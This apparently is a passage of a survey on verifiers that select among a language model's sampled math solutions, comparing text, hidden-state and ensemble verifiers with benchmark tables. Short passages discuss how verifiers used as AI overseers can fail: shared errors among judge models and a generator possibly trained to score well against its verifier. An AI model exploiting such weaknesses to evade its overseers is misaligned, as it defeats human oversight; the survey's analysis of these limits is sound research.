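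With code-davinci-002 as the generator, DiVeRSe reached 82.3% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for ordinary majority voting over 100 solutions. OpenAI had not disclosed the generator's size, so the size ratio is unknown. Varying the prompts alone raised majority voting to 80.0%, and the verifier added the other 2.3 points.

The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent for three generators, all with the varied prompts.

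| Generator | Majority voting | Highest-scoring solution | Votes weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

The davinci model has 175 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the verifier. With davinci as the generator, returning the solution the verifier scored highest beat voting. The verifier helped less as the generator improved. With code-davinci-002, returning the highest-scoring solution was 14 points worse than voting, so the verifier was useful only for weighting the votes.

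Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a smaller text encoder called EORM. Li and Zhu put its size at 55 million parameters, which is about 130 times smaller than a 7B generator. EORM gives each solution a single number, called its energy, and the system returns the solution with the lowest energy. Training compares every correct solution c to a problem with every wrong solution w to the same problem. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

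ln(1 + exp(E(c) − E(w))).

If the correct and wrong solutions in a pair have equal energy, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the correct solution's energy is lower by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is higher by 2. A problem with 64 correct and 192 wrong solutions provides 12,288 pairs, and the problem's loss is the average of the losses for those pairs. Problems whose candidates are all correct or all wrong contribute nothing.

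A loss that depends only on differences between solutions to the same problem suits best-of-n selection. A verifier trained to label each solution separately can reduce its loss by recognising which problems are easy, but this doesn't help it choose among candidates for one problem.

Jiang and colleagues trained EORM on about 15 million labelled solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems from five generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Choosing among 256 candidates, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 76.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 63.7% on MATH. Qwen2.5-7B started higher and gained much less, from 89.5% to 92.8% on GSM8K and from 63.4% to 65.8% on MATH. The starting figures are for a single answer, and the main results don't show how much a majority vote over the same 256 solutions would have improved on them.

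### Verifiers that read hidden states

As a language model writes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The last layer's hidden state determines which token the model is likely to write next. Earlier research found that hidden states also carry information about whether an answer is correct, so a verifier that uses them has less to work out from the text.

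Li and Zhu's verifier, HSRM, splits a solution into reasoning steps at blank lines and certain other line breaks. Its only input from each step is the generator's last-layer hidden state for the final token. If a generator wrote candidate B from the milk problem as three lines of working and an answer, HSRM would receive four lists of numbers and no text. Each list has 2,048 numbers for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest generator, and 5,120 for Qwen3-14B, the largest.

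HSRM first compresses each list to 256 numbers. A two-layer Transformer, the same type of network as the generator, then processes the steps together. Finally, HSRM averages the results over the steps and converts the average into one score. The whole verifier has 2 to 3 million parameters, so it is roughly 800 to more than 4,000 times smaller than the generators.

HSRM's training loss has the same form as EORM's, except that a higher score is better. Li and Zhu also tried training HSRM to label each solution separately, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 85.9% to 83.9% and made a negligible difference on MATH-500.

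Each combination of generator and benchmark had its own HSRM, trained on 64 solutions to each training problem. The training sets contained 500 problems for GSM8K, 150 each for MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and 20 for AIME. The verifier chose among eight solutions to each of the remaining problems. With Qwen3 generators of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, it matched or beat a 55M EORM in 15 of the 16 combinations of generator and benchmark. It also won all six comparisons with Llama generators of 1 to 8 billion parameters, by 3 to 8 points.

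EORM may have been at a disadvantage here because Li and Zhu trained their own version on candidate pools far smaller than the 15 million solutions that Jiang and colleagues used. For GSM8K, the pool held 32,000 solutions to 500 problems. A small text encoder has to learn to interpret mathematical writing from its training data, while HSRM starts from the hidden states of a generator that can already do so. The result is good evidence that hidden states help when labelled data is scarce, but a well-trained text verifier might do better.

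A 7B process reward model, the smaller of the two from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, was a stronger competitor. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K but trailed it on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME. Li and Zhu attribute the gap to the larger model's size and specialised training. Having only 20 training problems for AIME probably also held HSRM back.

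Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, used an even simpler verifier called SWIFT (ELHSR in an earlier version). For every token, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers and computes two weighted sums. One gives a reward r, and the other gives a weight g between 0 and 1. The solution's score is the weighted average

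Σ g·r / Σ g

over all its tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, some 30,000 times fewer than the generator.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems per benchmark and compared it with ready-made reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three generators and selection from 4, 16 and 64 candidates. AQuA-RAT is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

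| Verifier | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, 0.2–0.3M | 57.5 | 89.0 | 72.8 |
| Skywork, 8B | 52.9 | 85.4 | 70.2 |
| Eurus, 7B | 51.0 | 84.8 | 46.5 |
| Eurus, 7B, fine-tuned on SWIFT's training data | 51.1 | 88.4 | 67.9 |

SWIFT did best on all three benchmarks, but the last row suggests that training data explains much of its advantage on two of them. After training on the same labelled solutions, the 7B Eurus model came within a point of SWIFT on GSM8K and gained 21 points on AQuA-RAT. According to the AQuA-RAT prompt, an answer outside the required box would count as wrong, so a verifier could gain by learning to spot missing or badly formatted answers. On MATH, fine-tuning hardly helped Eurus, so SWIFT's 6-point lead there is better evidence for using hidden states.

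Training a verifier on solutions from the generator it will be used with also seems to help when there are more candidates to choose from. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy with the 7B process reward model of Wang and colleagues fell from 54.8% with 4 candidates to 43.4% with 64, well below the 53.0% for a single answer. With SWIFT, it rose from 80.0% to 87.6%. HSRM's accuracy also held up from 8 to 64 candidates, although it increased by at most 1.2 points.

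A related method, ReProbe (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026), uses small Transformers to read the generator's internal features. According to Li and Zhu, it reads them at every token and combines them into a score for each reasoning step. A system can therefore use ReProbe to guide a search during generation, whereas HSRM and SWIFT rank finished solutions.

Neither Li and Zhu nor Guo and colleagues include majority voting among their main baselines. This omission is important because DiVeRSe's much larger verifier scored 14 points below majority voting when used with its strongest generator.

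### How small is a hidden-state verifier?

HSRM's parameter count leaves out most of the computation behind its scores. When it scores a solution from Qwen3-14B, its input has already passed through all 14 billion of the generator's parameters. The verifier is effectively a 14B model with a small extra part that converts that model's internal state into a score. Including the generator's parameters in the verifier's size raises the verifier-to-generator ratio from one four-thousandth to slightly above 1.

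Parameter count matters little for SWIFT. Guo and colleagues cut its input from all of Llama-3.1-8B's layers to four, which left about 33,000 parameters, so few that a text verifier of that size could hardly process text at all. This version averaged 74.5% accuracy over the three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 74.6% for the full version.

HSRM uses hidden states that the generator has to compute anyway, so it needs about 100,000 times less compute per candidate than the 7B process reward model, which has to read every solution from the beginning. Its weights take up 4 to 7 megabytes of memory, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the 7B model.

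An outside overseer would have more trouble using a verifier that reads hidden states, since companies that sell access to their models usually don't expose them. Guo and colleagues tested a version of SWIFT that needs only logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, which are partly available for some closed models. It averaged 52.8% on MATH, 4.7 points below the full version but about level with the best ready-made reward model in the comparison.

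A hidden-state verifier's dependence on the generator also matters if the overseer doesn't trust the generator. A text verifier from another developer can detect a mistake that leaves no sign in the generator's hidden states, but a hidden-state verifier probably can't, because its input comes from the same computation that produced the mistake. It may still detect uncertainty that the written solution leaves out. Li and Zhu kept the generator frozen, so their results don't show whether these signals would persist if developers trained the generator to get high scores from the verifier.

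Both methods also need solutions labelled as correct or incorrect, though this requirement is modest in mathematics. With the 1.7B generator, HSRM reached 83.4% on GSM8K when trained on solutions to only 25 problems, and 86.2% when trained on solutions to 500. But on tasks where nobody can check the answers, there would be no labels to train on, so the verifier would have to be trained on tasks with known answers and transfer to the others.

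### Transfer to new problems and generators

Jiang and colleagues also tested EORM on unfamiliar generators. They trained five more versions, each without one generator's solutions, and tested each version on solutions from that generator. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Benchmark and generator | Single answer | EORM, generator not seen | EORM, generator seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 38.5 | 75.6 |
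| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 42.9 | 76.0 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 76.6 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 | 90.2 | 92.8 |
| MATH, Llama 2 7B | 2.5 | 7.8 | 21.8 |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 12.9 | 23.0 | 48.8 |
| MATH, DeepSeekMath 7B | 36.2 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 28.9 | 51.6 | 63.7 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

EORM's gain shrank with every generator whose solutions it had not been trained on. On MATH, it lost between about a third and five-sixths of its gain, depending on the generator. On GSM8K with Llama 3, it lost the entire gain. With Qwen2.5, the strongest generator, it improved on a single answer by less than a point, even with 256 candidates.

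EORM transferred better to new problems than to new generators. Jiang and colleagues tested it on problems it had not trained on, from the American competitions AIME 2024 and AMC, the SAT, and the Chinese university entrance exam. It raised average accuracy by 12.7 points for Llama 3 and 13.2 for Qwen2.5 when it had trained on that generator's solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, but by only 3.3 points for both when it had not. On AIME, Qwen2.5 alone solved 5 of the 30 problems, compared with 13 when EORM had trained on its solutions and 8 when it had not.

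These tests also include TTRL, a baseline that trains the generator to agree with the majority answer among its own samples and so needs no labels. It brought Qwen2.5 to an average of 73.5%, compared with 74.3% for EORM in its more favourable setting.

HSRM also transferred to new problems. Li and Zhu trained it only on GSM8K or only on MATH-500 and tested it on OlympiadBench with the same generators. HSRM beat EORM at every generator size and came close to the 7B process reward model. But accuracy with all the verifiers remained far below pass@8, so they often failed to select a correct solution when there was one.

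A trained HSRM can't simply be reused with a new generator. The hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-14B differ in length, and even when two models' hidden states have the same length, numbers in the same position may represent different things. Li and Zhu trained a new verifier for each model in the Llama tests, so their results show that the method works for another model family, but not that a trained verifier does. Guo and colleagues say that SWIFT also needs separate training for every generator. A major update to the generator might therefore require a new verifier.

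### Checking reasoning or recognising patterns

The losses with unfamiliar generators suggest that EORM relies heavily on features specific to each generator, such as its typical mistakes or how it presents an answer. If EORM mainly checked the mathematics, it shouldn't matter so much which model wrote the solution. Relying on these features would be a more specialised form of the coarse heuristics that Cobbe and colleagues suspected in their own verifiers.

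DiVeRSe provides some evidence of both checking and pattern recognition. In one example, Mark pays $5,400 for packs of cards and ends up with cards worth $6,500. A wrong solution gives his profit as $6,500 because it doesn't subtract the cost. All its arithmetic is correct, as in candidate B of the milk problem. A version of DiVeRSe's verifier that also scored individual steps gave the first three steps 64% to 72% and the faulty last one 41%, so it seems to have detected an error that checking the arithmetic would miss. But human reviewers also found that the verifier favoured tidy solutions. On questions where all the compared solutions were correct, 40% of randomly chosen ones contained unnecessary steps, compared with 31% of the verifier's top choices.

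Hidden-state verifiers seem to do little checking of their own. On GSM8K with the 1.7B generator, Li and Zhu's HSRM reached 86.1% accuracy when given only the last hidden state of each solution, compared with 86.3% when given the states of all the steps. They also replaced the Transformer with a simpler network that averages the steps and so ignores their order. It did about as well on GSM8K at every generator size. Neither of these versions follows the argument from one step to the next. If anything in the system does, it must be the generator, whose hidden state at the end of a solution can reflect everything before it.

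The scores that SWIFT gives to individual tokens are consistent with this. One problem asks for the smallest positive a for which all the roots of x³ + ax² + ax + 1 = 0 are real. The answer is 3, but a solution from Llama-3.1-8B used a wrong formula for the discriminant and got 2/√3. SWIFT correctly gave the solution a low score, but the largest negative contribution came from the end-of-response marker, not from the step with the wrong formula. Across Guo and colleagues' examples, tokens such as "answer" and "boxed" also tend to strongly affect the score.

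Some of the information in the hidden states may be little more than the generator's confidence. Li and Zhu compared HSRM with simple scores that need no training, such as the solution's length or the probability the generator gave it. The table gives HSRM's lead, in percentage points, over the simple score that worked best for each generator and benchmark.

| Benchmark | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator | 14B generator |
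|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.4 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| MATH-500 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| AIME | +1.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench | +1.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +0.6 |

HSRM leads the best simple score by an average of 0.6 points. This comparison favours the simple scores, because no single one was best throughout and a developer would have to pick one in advance. On AIME, one problem is worth 1.4 points, so the differences there mean very little. Even so, choosing the shortest solution, or the one to which the generator assigned the highest probability, often works almost as well as a trained verifier.

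Guo and colleagues found that a linear classifier reading the average hidden state from a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B could tell correct from incorrect MATH solutions about 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence that hidden states reveal correctness than it first appears, because the test mixed solutions to different problems. The classifier could do well partly by recognising hard problems, which doesn't help with choosing among solutions to the same one.

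Li and Zhu used a more relevant measure, the chance that HSRM ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one to the same problem. On GSM8K with the 1.7B generator, this was about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In their tests of different networks on MATH-500, the standard HSRM scored 0.60 with the 1.7B generator and 0.54 with the 14B one.

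## Combining several weak verifiers

Suppose three verifiers each judge 70% of solutions correctly and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such verifiers, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. But if the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the second and third verifiers add computation without improving accuracy. Whether several small verifiers can replace a large one therefore depends on how often they are wrong about the same solutions.

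Independent verdicts are especially useful because their effects on the odds multiply. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones raises the odds that an accepted solution is correct by a factor of 2.25. If three such independent verifiers all accept a solution, the odds rise by a factor of 11.4. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, 83% of the solutions that pass all three would be correct, compared with 49% for a single verifier. However, only 73% of the correct solutions would pass all three.

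Even very poor verifiers could be useful when combined in this way. When the generators in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment checked their own work, an acceptance raised the odds that a solution was correct by a factor of only 1.6, well below the 32 or so needed to overturn a three-to-one vote. If eight independent verifiers of that quality all accepted a solution, they would raise the odds by a factor of 43.

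### How Weaver weights its verifiers

The simplest way to combine verifiers is to average their scores, but this gives bad verifiers as much influence as good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected 33 reward models and prompted judges, and on MATH500 the best and worst were 27 points apart. With correctness labels for every solution, they could learn weights that beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, depending on the benchmark. Their system, Weaver (2025, revised August 2026), is designed to find good weights with very few labels.

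Weaver first turns every score into a vote. The scores come on different scales, so Weaver rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and sets a threshold for acceptance. It chooses the threshold using labelled solutions to about 1% of the problems, which is five problems in MATH500. On MATH500, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 88.1% accuracy, while thresholds based on labels for 5% of the problems gave 92.4%.

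Next, Weaver drops verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing, unless the generator's own accuracy is so high or low that such a verifier could be right. On MATH500, dropping only those that rejected almost everything raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.4%. Dropping only those that accepted almost everything lowered it to 83.4%, and dropping both kinds gave 90.8%. The rule as written would drop both kinds here, but Weaver's headline result is 93.4%, the same as the best of these options. The headline figure may therefore be a little higher because the researchers chose which verifiers to drop after seeing the results.

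The third step estimates how accurate each remaining verifier is from how often pairs of verifiers agree. An invented example shows how this can work without labels. Suppose verifiers A, B and C make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on correct and wrong solutions. A and B agree on 74% of solutions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If a is a verifier's accuracy, let c = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect verifier. For any pair,

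2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = c₁c₂,

so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives c² = 0.64 for A, so c = 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. B and C then come out at 80% and 70%.

The equations have a second solution in which c is negative and the three verifiers are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, so Weaver has to assume that most verifiers do better than guessing. This is one reason for dropping the poor verifiers first.

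Real verifiers have different true positive and true negative rates, so Weaver also needs the generator's accuracy p, which it estimates from the labelled problems. It then searches for the rates that best fit the whole set of observed votes. For each pair, the chance that both verifiers accept should be

p·TPR₁·TPR₂ + (1 − p)(1 − TNR₁)(1 − TNR₂).

Finally, Weaver combines the votes into a probability that each solution is correct, and returns the solution with the highest probability. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by TPR/(1 − TNR), and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/TNR. In the example, an acceptance from A multiplies the odds by 9, one from B by 4 and one from C by 2.3. If B and C accept a solution that A rejects, the combined factor is 1.04, so the votes almost cancel, whereas a simple majority vote would accept the solution.

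These accuracy estimates are reliable only if the verifiers' errors are independent. Suppose A and B are copies of one 70%-accurate verifier, and C is independent and also 70% accurate. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C 58% of the time. The same calculation then estimates the accuracy of A and B at 100% and that of C at 58%. Weaver would treat the duplicated verifier as infallible and give almost no weight to C, the only independent check on it.

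### Results on MATH500

The table shows Weaver's accuracy on MATH500, in percent, when choosing among 100 solutions from Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B. The RewardBench rows use the reward models that rank highest on that general test.

| Selection method | 70B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 78.0 | 49.8 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 69.0 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2 | 73.8 |
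| Average of the top ten on RewardBench | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 80.0 |
| Pass@100 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

With the 70B generator, Weaver reduced the generation-verification gap from 15.6 points under majority voting to 5.2. With the 8B generator, it reduced the gap from 30.2 points to 19.2, so it still selected wrong answers to many problems that the generator had solved at least once.

The weights seem to account for little of the improvement at 70B. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran Weaver on the same data and also tested a plain average of all the verifiers. The average reached 92.4%, a point below Weaver. The average of the top ten reward models in the table did much worse, so the choice of verifiers mattered far more than the weights.

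A single verifier could also have done as well on MATH500. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the best reward model reached 94.4% on its own, and the five most accurate reached 95.4% together. Picking these models required knowing the right answers, while Weaver mostly works without them. Combining verifiers was more useful on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the best single reward model reached only 58.4%, compared with 72.1% for Weaver.

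The 8B result is less certain. When Lee and colleagues ran Weaver's published code with labels for 5% of the problems, they got 74.8% instead of 80.0%, slightly below the plain average at 75.2%. They also report several typos in Weaver's results tables. By their figures, Weaver beat majority voting by about 5 points at this scale, half the improvement that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report.

### How weak the verifiers were

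In Weaver, "weak" means imperfect, and most of the verifiers were not small relative to the generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say the verifiers for the 70B generator had up to 72 billion parameters. For the same data, Lee and colleagues also list the generator itself, used as a judge, and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly six times the generator's size. In the 8B experiment, the largest verifiers had 8 billion parameters, the same as the generator.

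Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe a form of weak-to-strong verification. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 8B generator with its 8B verifiers came within 1.6 points of the 70B generator with majority voting. A system of small models can therefore nearly match a larger model, but this result doesn't show that small verifiers can judge the larger model's solutions, because they were never given those solutions.

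Only the distilled version of Weaver directly tests a small verifier on the large generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a text encoder with 396 million parameters, to predict the probability that the full ensemble would assign to a solution, given the problem. The encoder is about 1/177 the size of the 70B generator. On MATH500 it reached 91.4%, compared with 93.4% for the full ensemble and 83.0% for majority voting.

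To get this result, the researchers trained the small model on 80% of the benchmark and tested it on the other 20%. The training targets came from the ensemble and not from an answer key, but the ensemble first had to score all the training solutions. Accuracy fell quickly with less training data:

| Share of MATH500 used for training | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 78.4 | 80.7 | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.4 |

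When trained on 5% of the problems, the small model was about as accurate as a single answer from the generator, and it needed 20% to match majority voting. It therefore works well as a verifier for one generator's solutions to one kind of problem, after a much larger system has judged many similar solutions. Jiang and colleagues' even smaller text verifier lost much of its benefit on unfamiliar generators, and the distilled model might too. Lee and colleagues note that any fixed model of this kind could fail when the problems change.

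Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that the distilled model retains about 98% of Weaver's total accuracy, but the generator would have achieved most of that accuracy without a verifier. On MATH500, the distilled model kept 8.4 of the 10.4 points that Weaver gained over majority voting, or 81%.

The Weaver paper gives different figures for the compute saved by distillation. It reports savings of both 99.97% and 97.3%, and describes the reduction as three orders of magnitude. But it also reports that full Weaver uses 35.35 exaFLOPs per problem and the distilled version uses 1.01, where an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. That is a saving of 97.1%, or a factor of 35.

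The figures are consistent if both totals include about 1.00 exaFLOP for generating the 100 solutions. The compute for verification alone would then fall from 34.35 exaFLOPs to about 0.01, a saving of 99.97%. The paper's report that the small model adds 0.57% to generation compute supports this reading, because 0.57% is the ratio of 400 million parameters to 70 billion. The remaining difference between 97.1% and 97.3% may come from rounding.

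Total compute for generation and verification falls by about 97%, not counting the compute needed to run the ensemble on the training problems. The same figures imply that full Weaver uses about 34 times as much compute to check solutions as to write them.

### FUSE and weighting without labels

Weaver multiplies the evidence from all its verifiers, which is valid only if all of them are independent of one another once we know whether a solution is correct. Lee and colleagues designed FUSE to rely on a weaker assumption, that any three verifiers are independent in this sense. FUSE uses no labels.

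FUSE first tests the independence assumption on the scores. It measures how the votes of two verifiers i and j vary together (their covariance, Σᵢⱼ) and computes a similar quantity for three verifiers, Tᵢⱼₖ. If every trio is independent, the ratio Tᵢⱼₖ/Σᵢⱼ depends only on verifier k and should be the same for every choice of i and j. Large variation in this ratio means that some verifiers share errors. Small variation supports independence but doesn't prove it.

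FUSE then does the following:

1. It adjusts each verifier's threshold for acceptance to make this variation as small as possible.
2. It estimates the verifiers' true positive and true negative rates from the covariances, and drops any verifier that appears to do worse than guessing.
3. For every trio of verifiers, it calculates the probability that each solution is correct, then averages over the trios. With 33 verifiers there are 5,456 of them.
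4. It treats these averages as provisional labels and uses them to fit a weighted combination of the original scores, which picks the final solution.

The adjustments seem to be necessary. Lee and colleagues also tried the older statistical method that FUSE builds on, which assumes that all the verifiers are independent. It did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 tests on Weaver's data.

FUSE can learn separate weights for each problem, which helps when a verifier is good at some subjects and bad at others. In a test that mixed mathematics with science and general knowledge, FUSE with the 8B generator beat Weaver by 4.3 points when Weaver had labels from every benchmark, and by 6.8 points when all of Weaver's labels came from science questions.

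The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Lee and colleagues report. The methods chose among 100 solutions per problem on MATH500 and 50 on the other two sets. The researchers used the correct answers to identify the "best verifier", the one with the highest balanced accuracy. Weaver and logistic regression, a standard way to learn weights, both had labels for 5% of the problems.

| Selection method | MATH500, 70B | MATH500, 8B | IMO Shortlist | Humanity's Last Exam |
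|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 78.0 | 49.9 | 53.3 | 52.1 |
| Majority voting | 82.4 | 69.6 | 57.7 | – |
| Best verifier | 87.2 | 82.8 | 59.7 | 53.5 |
| Plain average | 92.4 | 75.2 | 63.8 | 51.4 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 51.2 |
| FUSE | 92.8 | 83.9 | 63.8 | 54.3 |
| Logistic regression | 96.2 | 88.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 |

On MATH500, logistic regression did best with both generators. Its 2,500 labelled training solutions came from only 25 problems, and a developer can usually find answers to that many. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that with labels for five problems, it reached only 70.5%, worse than a single answer. Methods that need few or no labels are therefore most useful where reliable answers are very scarce, which they seldom are in school and competition mathematics.

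The verifier with the highest balanced accuracy reached 87.2% with the 70B generator, well below the 94.4% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report for their best reward model. This may be partly because balanced accuracy is a poor measure of how reliable a verifier's highest scores are.

The IMO Shortlist set contains 123 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts altered so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. A 30B Qwen3 reasoning model generated the solutions, and nine open models with 8B to 70B parameters judged them. The plain average tied with FUSE and beat every other method.

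Lee and colleagues explain that these nine verifiers were almost equally accurate and nearly independent. Equal weights are then close to ideal, so estimating them can only introduce errors. The result is also good evidence that combining weak verifiers can help. Most of the nine were only slightly better than guessing at classifying solutions, but averaging them beat the best single verifier by 4.1 points and majority voting by 6.1. These differences are about five and eight problems, so their exact size is uncertain.

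Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many subjects. Lee and colleagues used 649 of them, including 141 in mathematics, keeping only those the generator had answered correctly at least once, so a perfect verifier would have scored 100%. The generator was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then one of the strongest models. FUSE scored only 2.2 points higher than a single answer, and the plain average did slightly worse than choosing at random. The verifiers included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so their size alone doesn't explain the small gain. Four of the stronger verifiers also had clearly correlated scores, which left less independent evidence to combine.

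### Many prompts from two small models

Running dozens of different models is cumbersome. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, instead created up to 20 verifiers by giving different instructions to Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both small and cheap for their time. One verifier might check the mathematics step by step, while another checks unit conversions. Each verifier answers yes or no, and the system returns the solution with the most approvals.

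In one example, five verifiers judged a wrong solution to a MATH problem. One approved it without working through the steps. Another, which had to check unit conversions, approved it because the problem contained no units. The other three found the mistake, so the majority was right.

Lifshitz and colleagues used separate validation problems to choose the set of verifiers for each subject. The table compares the accuracy of these sets with that of majority voting and an 8B reward model on 300 MATH problems, with 16 candidates per problem.

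| Generator | Several prompted verifiers (%) | Majority voting (%) | 8B reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.7 | 51.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 61.0 | 54.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 62.3 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 66.0 | 59.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 72.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.0 | 74.7 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 |

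Lifshitz and colleagues cite the results for Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o as evidence that weaker verifiers can improve a stronger generator. Both generators scored 8 points higher with the verifiers than with a single answer. Compared with majority voting, Gemini-1.5-Pro scored 2.4 points higher and GPT-4o scored a point lower, a difference of only three problems. The prompted verifiers beat voting by 4 to 7 points with four of the six weaker generators. This resembles other studies, in which a fixed verifier adds less as the generator improves.

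When Gemini-1.5-Flash generated 256 solutions per problem, majority voting and the reward model both levelled off at around 61% accuracy, while the ensemble of prompted verifiers reached 69%. A wrong solution that one verifier scores highly can still lose if the others score it low, so an ensemble may be less prone to over-optimisation.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had less success with the same approach. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the only judge, with different instructions, and got 81.3% on MATH500 with the 70B generator, compared with 83.0% for majority voting. The judge and the generator were the same model, which probably made it harder for the judge to find the generator's errors. With the 8B generator, the method scored 3.6 points below majority voting.

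Asking one verifier repeatedly is even less useful. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined a single verifier's scores from five different prompts on MATH500, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.2% for the best reward model and from 90.2% to 88.1% for the best judge. Five different judges together reached 93.4%. Lee and colleagues explain mathematically that averaging repeated scores from one verifier removes random variation but leaves its systematic mistakes in place.

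### How much independent evidence an ensemble contains

Statisticians have a simple formula for the information that correlated votes contain. If k verifiers have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten verifiers are worth 3.6 and 33 are worth 4.5. However many a developer adds, the total stays below 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case.

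Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to ten judges made by giving each of five open models two different prompts. The judges picked the better of two responses. Their average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. If the nine had been independent, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge.

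The weighting methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. This differs from Weaver's results partly because Kohli's nine judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%, while Weaver's verifiers varied widely in quality. Weights can reduce the influence of a bad verifier, but they can't correct a mistake that all the verifiers share.

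Weaver's verifiers are probably not independent, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.02 between the verifiers' scores on MATH500. Large positive and negative correlations can cancel in an average, and Lee and colleagues found both between reward models on the general-knowledge questions in the same collection. The collection also seems to count one process reward model three times, using the average, highest and lowest of its step scores, and these three entries are unlikely to make independent errors.

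Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Kohli measured correlations in best-of-n selection for mathematics. They also compared errors across different questions, whereas best-of-n needs verifiers that make different mistakes on several solutions to the same problem. Kohli's reference labels were the majority opinions of 100 people on often ambiguous sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. Mathematics problems have clearer answers, and the IMO Shortlist experiment shows that nearly independent verifiers exist for them.

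### Whether better models make more similar errors

If models make more of the same errors as they improve, combining strong verifiers will help less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

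*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The paper warns that developers may rely more on AI oversight just as the overseers' mistakes become more similar.

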